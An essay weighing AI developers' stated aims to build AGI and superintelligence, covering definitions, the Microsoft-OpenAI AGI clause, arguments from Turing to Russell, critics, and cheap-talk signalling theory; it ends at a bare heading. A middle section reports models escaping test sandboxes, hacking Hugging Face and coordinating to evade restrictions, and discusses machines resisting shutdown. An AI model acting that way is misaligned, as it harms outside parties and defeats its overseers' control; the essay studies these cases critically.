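# How seriously to take AI risk when developers say they aim to match or surpass human intelligence

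## What AI developers say they are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Neither term has an agreed technical definition, but both now appear in the mission statements, contracts and announcements of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

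*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) traces the goal of matching human intelligence to the beginnings of AI research. It quotes the British mathematician Alan Turing, who helped to found computer science and wrote in 1950 of the hope that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Today large companies pursue this goal as a business, and some of their leaders say that success could end in catastrophe.

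### The developers' own wording

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states its aim most explicitly. In its April 2018 charter, it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and adds, "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019.

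That definition is more concrete than most, but it is still ambiguous. To "outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker or the best one. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most hours worked or most wages paid. Much paid work is also manual, so a program that beat professionals at every desk job but could not do physical work would meet the definition only on some of these readings.

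Elsewhere, OpenAI defines AGI more loosely. Its *About* page describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and the comparison with paid work. In an April 2025 court filing against Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Taken literally, that would include a chess program, though the lawyers presumably meant it as shorthand.

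Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also raised the target. Kolt quotes a June 2025 post in which Altman wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, gives OpenAI's goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of" as many people as possible. It repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but does not define AGI.

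Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is more reserved. It traces its work on "building general AI systems" to 2010 and writes that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence", could drive one of history's greatest transformations. But its one-line mission, as given in *Finding humour in AI*, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", with no mention of AGI. Its researchers have still worked on defining AGI. Kolt's list of rival proposals includes a 2024 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the laboratory, which replaces the single threshold with a series of levels.

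Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly uses other terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Kolt summarizes this as a great many highly intelligent models that can use computers and the internet, finish weeks-long tasks without supervision and work together. This describes something coming, but doesn't specify what Anthropic itself intends. Its intentions are clearer in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before its first sale of shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

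Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a laboratory in June 2025 explicitly to pursue superintelligence. Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, which, unlike the other developers' goals, doesn't specify a level of capability. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told interviewers that the company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI the group's primary objective in February 2025, and by September he was calling superintelligence its ultimate objective.

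Most of the leading companies, in two competing countries, share this aim, but the vocabulary is much less settled. Kolt defines superintelligence as AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities", which is nearly the same as OpenAI's definition of AGI. Kolt also classes Amodei's "country of geniuses" as superintelligence, though Amodei does not use that word for it. Two people can therefore agree that a company is "building superintelligence" and have quite different machines in mind.

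### Aims, forecasts and warnings

Developers make three kinds of statement about these systems, and news coverage often fails to distinguish them. The first is an aim, which states what a developer is trying to build. For example, OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promises to attempt to build AGI directly. An aim can be insincere, but later events cannot make it false, because a company that tries for thirty years and fails was still trying.

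In January 2026 Amodei published a 19,000-word essay arguing that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. That puts the date at roughly January 2028, but "could" makes the forecast much weaker, because it would still be true if the date passed without the event. Amodei made a stronger claim later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That essay relies on scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers put more computing power into them. If those laws hold "for only a year or two longer", Amodei wrote, powerful AI is the likely result. Anyone scoring that forecast has to check whether the scaling laws held as well as whether powerful AI arrived.

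A developer may warn that its own product could cause grave harm if it succeeds. On 26 October 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic had warned prospective investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list in a prospectus anything that might later hurt shareholders, and Anthropic gave about 94 of some 300 pages to risks, so the warning may partly reflect caution about lawsuits. But Nolan notes that most companies in this position list only risks from competition, regulation and the economy.

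A single sentence can combine a forecast with a warning and leave out the developer's aim. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei's January essay warned of the imminent "real danger" that super-human intelligence would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well. "Imminent" is a forecast and "real danger" is a warning, but the sentence doesn't mention that Amodei runs one of the companies trying to build this intelligence. In the essay itself, Amodei wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without saying who would hand it over. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the prospectus, where existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. The omission matters because a developer can give up an aim, while presenting the same project only as a forecast makes it seem beyond anyone's control.

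### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A company with a vague aim can redefine it or claim to have met it without changing anything in its research. Outsiders usually have little reason to object, but Microsoft had a reason because, for almost seven years, its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its new investor. The two companies therefore had to define AGI. Their contract, which became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

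According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, the six directors of OpenAI's own nonprofit would determine when the company had reached AGI, and any such system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Microsoft otherwise had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, describe such a finding as the only risk to that access.

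In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement that defined AGI in terms of profit. According to the account Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the older test of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work, so a system would have to pass both.

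Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A firm could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that many people want, while a system that outperformed most workers might earn little if competitors sold the same thing cheaply. But a profit threshold does protect an investor against a premature announcement, which was probably its purpose. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so a machine could have met the 2019 definition and still fallen short of the 2023 profit threshold for years.

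In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less depended on that decision than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI came first. But both companies still had an interest in when AGI was confirmed. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would therefore have benefited from an early confirmation and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft also held a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI by then, worth about $135 billion. The announcement did not include the test that the panel would apply.

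On 27 February 2026 the two companies stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that the revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is hard to dispute if the payments no longer depend on what OpenAI builds.

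Altman had restated the AGI mission one day earlier. OpenAI kept the mission after the contractual test ended, and none of the changes to the terms reflected a discovery about what AI can do. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's aim is insincere, since companies renegotiate for ordinary commercial reasons and a contract has to be more precise than a mission. But it does mean that an announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived is of little use unless one knows which definition the speaker is using, who judged, and who gains. The same is true of declarations from outside the companies. Kolt cites a 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, whose title says the evidence is clear on whether AI already has human-level intelligence.

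One of OpenAI's safety commitments also depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Amodei's forecast for powerful AI is close to those odds and that timeframe, and he heads Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as safety-conscious. But for the promise to apply, someone would have to decide that powerful AI is AGI and that Anthropic qualifies, and OpenAI has left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Because AGI is so loosely defined, it is hard to tell when the promise takes effect or whether OpenAI has broken it.

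Although these definitions are vague, nearly all of them, apart from the profit threshold, describe machines that match or exceed people across most mental work. The disputes are about which machines would qualify. A developer may therefore be working toward such machines even if it can't say exactly when it will have succeeded.

### Four separate questions

Whether to take the stated aim seriously is really four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

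The documents alone will not show whether the developers mean what they say. Nolan and Mowshowitz read the same prospectus within two days of each other. Nolan found perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz found a company playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound normal.

Whether developers can succeed is a separate question from whether they are sincere. Sincere developers can fail, and a company that talked about AGI only to raise money could still succeed, because it would have the money, the chips and the researchers. Kolt thinks superintelligence may at some point become possible, but grants that there are "compelling reasons" to doubt that it is feasible, and cites among others Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

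According to Semafor's summary, Amodei thinks an AI disaster is plausible but not inevitable, and could happen in several ways: the AI itself might seize power, autocratic states might use it for repression, or individuals might use it to make biological weapons. A person could find one of these likely and another far-fetched. Developers have also worried too much before. Altman now calls OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry".

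Attainability and danger are easy to confuse, because a single number often contains both. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If only a system of the kind the developers are aiming at could do that, the figure is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(they build it) × P(catastrophe, given that they build it)

Suppose one reader gives the developers a 50 percent chance of success and thinks success would carry a 20 percent risk of disaster, which makes the overall risk 10 percent. Another reader is certain they will succeed but puts the risk that follows at 10 percent, and so reaches the same overall figure. The two would look for different evidence and might well want different policies, because signs that progress was stalling could reassure the first reader, while only signs that the systems were safe could reassure the second.

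The last question is what to do while the other three remain open. Developers' statements can't settle it, because the answer depends on what people would give up by taking precautions, how much warning there will be, and whether people could still act once the other questions were answered.

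## The argument from the stated aim

People who want action on AI risk often start from what the developers say they are doing. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Capable, well-funded people are trying to build machines that match or surpass human intelligence.
2. Nothing anyone knows rules such machines out.
3. Such machines would be dangerous by default, meaning unless someone first works out how to control them.
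4. Working that out may take longer than building the machines.
5. So the prospect deserves preparation now.

The argument doesn't depend on the developers being likely to succeed or on when they might, so a missed forecast can't refute it. But the conclusion is vague, since "preparation" could mean anything from research grants to a worldwide ban. Popular versions tend to leave out the fourth step, but without it people could wait to prepare until the machines were nearly finished.

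### From Turing to Russell

The argument is much older than the companies. Alan Turing's talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) aired on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion program. The technology barely existed at the time, and Turing's claim was conditional. He thought that if machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control".

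I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how building one intelligent machine could lead to better ones. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one, after which science would develop explosively. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it had none.

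Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In its best-known line, Good calls this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

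Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued from the field's own ambitions in *The Future of AI*, his slides for a 2013 conference panel. He wrote that researchers worked on AI because they wanted to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and believed they could. He then asked what would happen if they succeeded, and answered that it would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event in human history". He also quoted Good's line about the last invention, but left out its condition.

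In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined a superior alien civilization emailing humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." The aliens receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Henshall retells the story in a profile for TIME and reports that Russell said "humanity returned to the office" after more than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

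The joke works because people would react to such an email even if they knew almost nothing about the aliens. But the developers are announcing an attempt that might fail, not a certain arrival, and they could stop, whereas nobody on Earth could call off the aliens. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called it a "conceptual trap" to treat AI systems as though they had landed in a spaceship and the only job left were to make them safe.

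*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the fullest short version of the argument. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. If humans build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. Russell expects this to go badly under what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a sufficiently competent machine will sacrifice whatever they left out, even without malice or consciousness. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since that would prevent it from achieving its objective.

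Today's language models don't fit this description very well, because developers first train them to imitate human writing. Russell said in 2024 that this made things worse, because a system that imitates people is likely to pick up human goals and pursue them for itself. It is a little suspicious when a conclusion stays the same after its main argument is replaced, but both arguments here rest on the fact that developers can't yet reliably specify what a system will try to do.

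### The argument in politics

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* notes in its opening paragraph that many leading companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do this safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, and tens of thousands of people have since signed the statement.

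Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition, defended it by again citing the developers' own views. In a comment in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he said that the people developing superintelligence see a significant chance that it will wipe out humanity, and that requiring adequate safety measures is therefore not much to ask.

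Senator Bernie Sanders made the same argument in September 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his remark that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had previously called for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Sanders asks whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

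Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The Statement is much narrower, covering only AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. So the bill would probably ban what OpenAI calls AGI. If Chen and colleagues are right that AI already has human-level intelligence, the bill might also ban some systems that people use today.

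Sanders and Russell both treat the developers as witnesses to the danger as well as to the aim. This is effective rhetoric, but anyone who thinks the companies exaggerate for publicity will discount their testimony on both points. The argument doesn't depend on their testimony to show the danger, though, because Turing and Good had no AI company to promote when they described machines that might escape human control.

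### What an aim adds to a possibility

Many dangerous machines are physically possible, but few people worry about them because nobody is building them. Once capable people are trying to build one, someone works on each known obstacle. Unlike an asteroid's approach, AI development can be sped up by spending on researchers and chips, and early progress can attract more funding.

Russell's estimate of the prize gives some idea of how much money the aim might attract. Suppose general-purpose AI raised living standards everywhere to the level of the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of that size has a present value of

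($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13.5 quadrillion

If the technology took twenty years to phase in, the figure would fall to $6.8 quadrillion. Even one percent of that is $68 trillion. The calculation assumes that the machines can do the work and that political conditions allow the gains to spread, so it is better evidence of what investors might hope for than of what they will get, but that hope is enough to keep them investing. In his 2024 talk, Russell compared the prize to a magnet in the future whose pull grows as developers approach it, making it harder to stop.

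Effort can also go in the wrong direction. Russell thinks that large language models, which have received most of the money, may be a detour on the way to AGI. Directed effort makes success more likely than no effort would, but we can't tell from the effort alone how much more likely.

The aim also changes which outcome people should fear. Most engineering is dangerous when it fails, as when a bridge falls down or a reactor leaks, so more competent engineers make the public safer. With AI of the kind Turing described, the danger comes from a machine that works extremely well, so doubts about whether a developer can build one are reassuring.

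Developers would object that this misdescribes their aim. OpenAI promises "safe and beneficial AGI" in its charter, so a catastrophe would count as a failure by its own standard. That is fair, and it means the dangerous outcome is a partial success, in which a company builds AGI but cannot control it. If talent and money tend to remove obstacles to building AGI, they should also tend to remove obstacles to making it safe. But Russell told TIME that general-purpose AI felt "much more likely" to come first.

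### Whether the aim is attainable

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* tries to avoid assuming anything about what is possible. Its writer, who doubts that AGI would kill everyone, imagines a neighbor who does chemistry experiments at home. The neighbor says his latest experiment might help cure cancer or might level the apartment building. The writer argues that anyone would call the police, whether or not they believed him.

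How much a developer's stated aim should worry us depends partly on whether the aim is achievable. People would worry if a neighbor said he was mixing chemicals that might blow up their building, because chemicals do explode. If he said he was trying to summon a demon that might destroy it, they would worry about his mental health rather than their own safety.

A stated aim shows what someone wants, but it can't show that the goal is achievable. People have spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines. Some of them were sincere, skilled and well funded, but none had any chance of success because the laws of thermodynamics rule such machines out.

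Physics rules out perpetual motion machines, but Russell argues that no comparable law forbids machines from matching or surpassing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he responds to a report by a group of AI researchers which said that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". The report gave no evidence for this, and he asks what evidence there could be "that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain". The brain is itself an arrangement of atoms, so general intelligence is possible in some physical system, whereas nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine.

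This answers the comparison, but the brain shows only that human-level intelligence is possible, not that anything far beyond it is. Russell bases that further claim on the advantages computers already have in speed, memory and the amount of information they can take in. Good suggested in a note to the 1962 essay that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy. That limit wouldn't apply to a machine, but he added that a brain with too many neurons could be impossible to organize, which might limit machines too.

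Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. Russell agrees that no single scale of intelligence exists, and he expects no single moment at which AI overtakes people, but the danger doesn't require such a moment.

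The larger gap is between what physics allows and what particular companies can do. Russell mocks the researchers who said superhuman AI was impossible by comparing them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The comparison also weakens his argument, because nothing known rules out a cure for cancer, yet most cancers still lack one after many brilliant people have spent decades and vast sums looking.

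In 2022 Russell wrote that AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, which are inherently unpredictable, and endorsed the AI pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 guess of "five to 500 years". He also called the language understanding of the systems of the time "brittle and often parrot-like". Later models have improved far beyond that description, so here he expected too little. The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake about atomic energy shortly before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The premise that nothing rules out machines matching or surpassing human intelligence still holds, but judging how likely developers are to succeed requires other evidence.

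### Whether capability brings power

The most developed challenge to the premise about danger is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

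Narayanan and Kapoor object to the step from intelligence to power in Russell's reasoning. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains the disagreement using a diagram from their essay. On the view they reject, a more capable system is more or less automatically more powerful, so safety depends on keeping powerful systems under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene earlier, by deciding how much power a capable system gets. A brilliant financial adviser can't move a client's money without authority over the account, and the same could be true of a brilliant program. On this view, safety lies mostly in institutions, incentives and rules, along with familiar tools such as monitoring and limits on access.

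Russell's best-known answer to people who expect to keep control is that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it. "Just switch it off" is therefore no more of a plan than trying to beat AlphaGo, the world-champion Go program, by "putting stones on the right squares". The comparison partly assumes what it needs to prove, that the machine will be able to act against the switch. AlphaGo wins because the rules give it a move every time its opponent has one. However well it plays, it can't stop someone from unplugging it, because nobody has given it a way to act outside the game.

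A better reply is that developers and their customers have strong reasons to give AI systems power. An assistant that can spend money and run software unsupervised is worth more than one that has to ask permission. As dkalish points out, the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will push institutions to remove the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't mean AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies.

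Some forms of power also don't depend on anyone's permission. In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI's economic effects have to wait for firms to reorganize, but acknowledged that an attacker who deliberately misuses AI can cause harm without that delay. They had human attackers in mind, but the same point applies to an AI system if it can itself break into computers.

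So "dangerous by default" describes a machine together with the access it has or can take. Whether the premise is true depends partly on how well developers contain their systems, and some evidence about that emerged in the summer of 2026.

### Models that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that someone had hacked it. According to Shalev, it didn't know who. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were two of its own models. According to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), the models had escaped a sealed test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broken into the platform's infrastructure.

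The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in its announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. According to the office, one message read, "We should obey collective", and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

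Hoque reports in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four such cases. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, though it found no attempt to conceal it. Meta has acknowledged a similar incident.

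These cases look more like Russell's mechanism than like a revolt. The models' goal was to succeed at a hacking exercise, and in pursuing it they harmed people the exercise was never meant to affect. The cases also weaken the claim that people decide how much power a capable system gets, because nobody at OpenAI gave its models access to Hugging Face and the models were good enough at hacking to get it themselves.

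Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that the causes were ordinary, such as a bad configuration and slow monitoring, and that better engineering can fix them. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. But these companies are among the best placed to contain a model, and they failed while running tests they had designed themselves. If control depends on institutions, these were not yet good enough to control models much less capable than the ones they hope to build.

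The incidents are much weaker evidence that superintelligence is close. On 25 July Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or prediction. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who replied that the Hugging Face breach doesn't prove it. Skilled people already break into companies.

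### Harm from the attempt alone

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport accepts that the developers mean what they say. But in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible. If one is possible, he believes it is many technical innovations away and that making language models larger won't be enough. The companies answer that their models will design better models, which Newport dismisses as an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s. That idea is Good's mechanism, and it is also the plan Anthropic gave its investors.

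Newport still wants governments to intervene. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way, and he cites the Hugging Face attack as an example. By his account, OpenAI wanted to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence, so it added dangerous features to a common technology, removed restrictions and released large numbers of agents into a poorly contained environment. Newport compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

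In the numbered argument, the stated aim matters because the developers might achieve it, whereas for Newport it matters because it predicts how the companies will behave. His argument depends on the developers being sincere, but someone who thinks they have no chance of building superintelligence could still accept it.

The harm in Newport's example is real, but its cause is less certain. He says that people connected to the companies have persuaded him that futurist beliefs drive much of the companies' irresponsible behavior. But he also admits that OpenAI may have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares. A company with no interest in superintelligence might run the same test to sell security software, and anyone could make a configuration error like Anthropic's. The incidents show that attempts to build more capable AI can do harm, but not that belief in superintelligence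 made the companies careless.

Newport's confidence that the danger is limited is harder to defend. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which follows only if the developers can't succeed. But "we don't know whether it is possible" supports uncertainty, not the flat statement that OpenAI and Anthropic can't do it. A reader made a similar complaint in a comment on the essay, pointing out that leading models had gone from about 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning benchmark, to solving it completely within the year.

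### What would count as preparation

The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. When to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger will arrive.

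The asteroid comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a distant risk can always wait. But astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, while people preparing for superintelligence don't know what kind of machine they will face, so some early preparation will be for the wrong kind. In 2019, for example, Russell was designing remedies for machines with fixed objectives, and within a few years the leading systems worked differently.

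Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer resilience, by which they mean strengthening defenses throughout society so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. They distrust restrictions that are precautionary, that burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or that bypass normal lawmaking. Sanders's bill has the first two features but not the third. They also doubt that a ban could last. Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas basic AI techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

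The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's economic effects, but *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asks whether AI is normal at all. By their account, he answers that it isn't, because its dangers can emerge without even the developers expecting them. Resilience is difficult to build against a danger that nobody has identified, and they report that Thompson thinks the possibility of such dangers justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

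OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would prepare differently, by building more of the AI that Sanders wants to prohibit. In a passage that Willison quotes, Pachocki calls the need for defenses against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, although he adds that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd".

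## How much a statement of intent proves

Pachocki may be right that the world needs smarter models quickly, but he is recommending what his employer sells. Most of what developers say about AGI has this problem, because the people best placed to know also gain when others believe them. Economists and judges have worked out in some detail how far to trust people in that position.

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, hearing the statement should not change how likely anyone thinks the claim is.

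### Cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define their subject as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may still affect what a listener believes. Their example is Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer doesn't know, and wants to give her a demanding job only if her ability is high. If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it even if her ability is low, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing.

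Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the case in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate but only somewhat. In a simple version of their model, the truth is a number t that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to act on t, while the speaker wants the listener to act on t + b. Exact claims can't be credible, because the listener would discount them and the speaker would inflate them further. A crude claim can be. Suppose the speaker says "low" when t is below some point x and "high" when it is above. The listener acts on the middle of whichever range the speaker names, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. At x itself the speaker must be indifferent between the two words, so the speaker's preferred action lies halfway between the listener's two responses:

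x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

If b is 0.1, the speaker says "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. Once b reaches 0.25, the low range disappears and the listener learns nothing.

Forecasts of AGI fit this model fairly well if t stands for how near AGI is. If a developer wants people to think AGI is a little nearer than it really is, the developer can credibly say "near" or "not near" but can't credibly give a year, and "near" will cover many cases. Forecasts have one advantage over ordinary cheap talk because listeners can check them later. That restrains a speaker only if the forecast has a definite date and the speaker still cares about being right when that date arrives.

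Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about the speaker's own plans, such as a stated aim. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once people believe it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. Their example has two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If Artemis hunts rabbits while Calliope hunts stag, Artemis gets 8 and Calliope gets nothing. If Artemis announces that she will hunt stag, her announcement is self-committing, because once Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. It is not self-signaling, because Artemis would say the same thing if she planned to hunt rabbits, to get 8 instead of 7.

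A developer that announces it is building AGI is in much the same position as Artemis. The announcement isn't self-signaling, because a company that privately planned to sell office software would still want investors and recruits to think it had a more ambitious goal. But if they believe the announcement, the company fills up with researchers who came to build AGI and shareholders who invested for that purpose. The aim then becomes hard to abandon, so a company that was insincere at first can come to mean what it said.

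Developers also speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, describe a firm that wants its bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Neither would believe the firm in private, but both may believe what it says in public, because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other. Talk of dangerous AGI might similarly attract investors while inviting regulation. But this would make developers more credible only if regulation cost them about as much as investors bring in. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the US government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump acted as "chief enabler" of the race to AGI. If so, both audiences reward the same message, and saying it in public adds no credibility.

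### Costly signals

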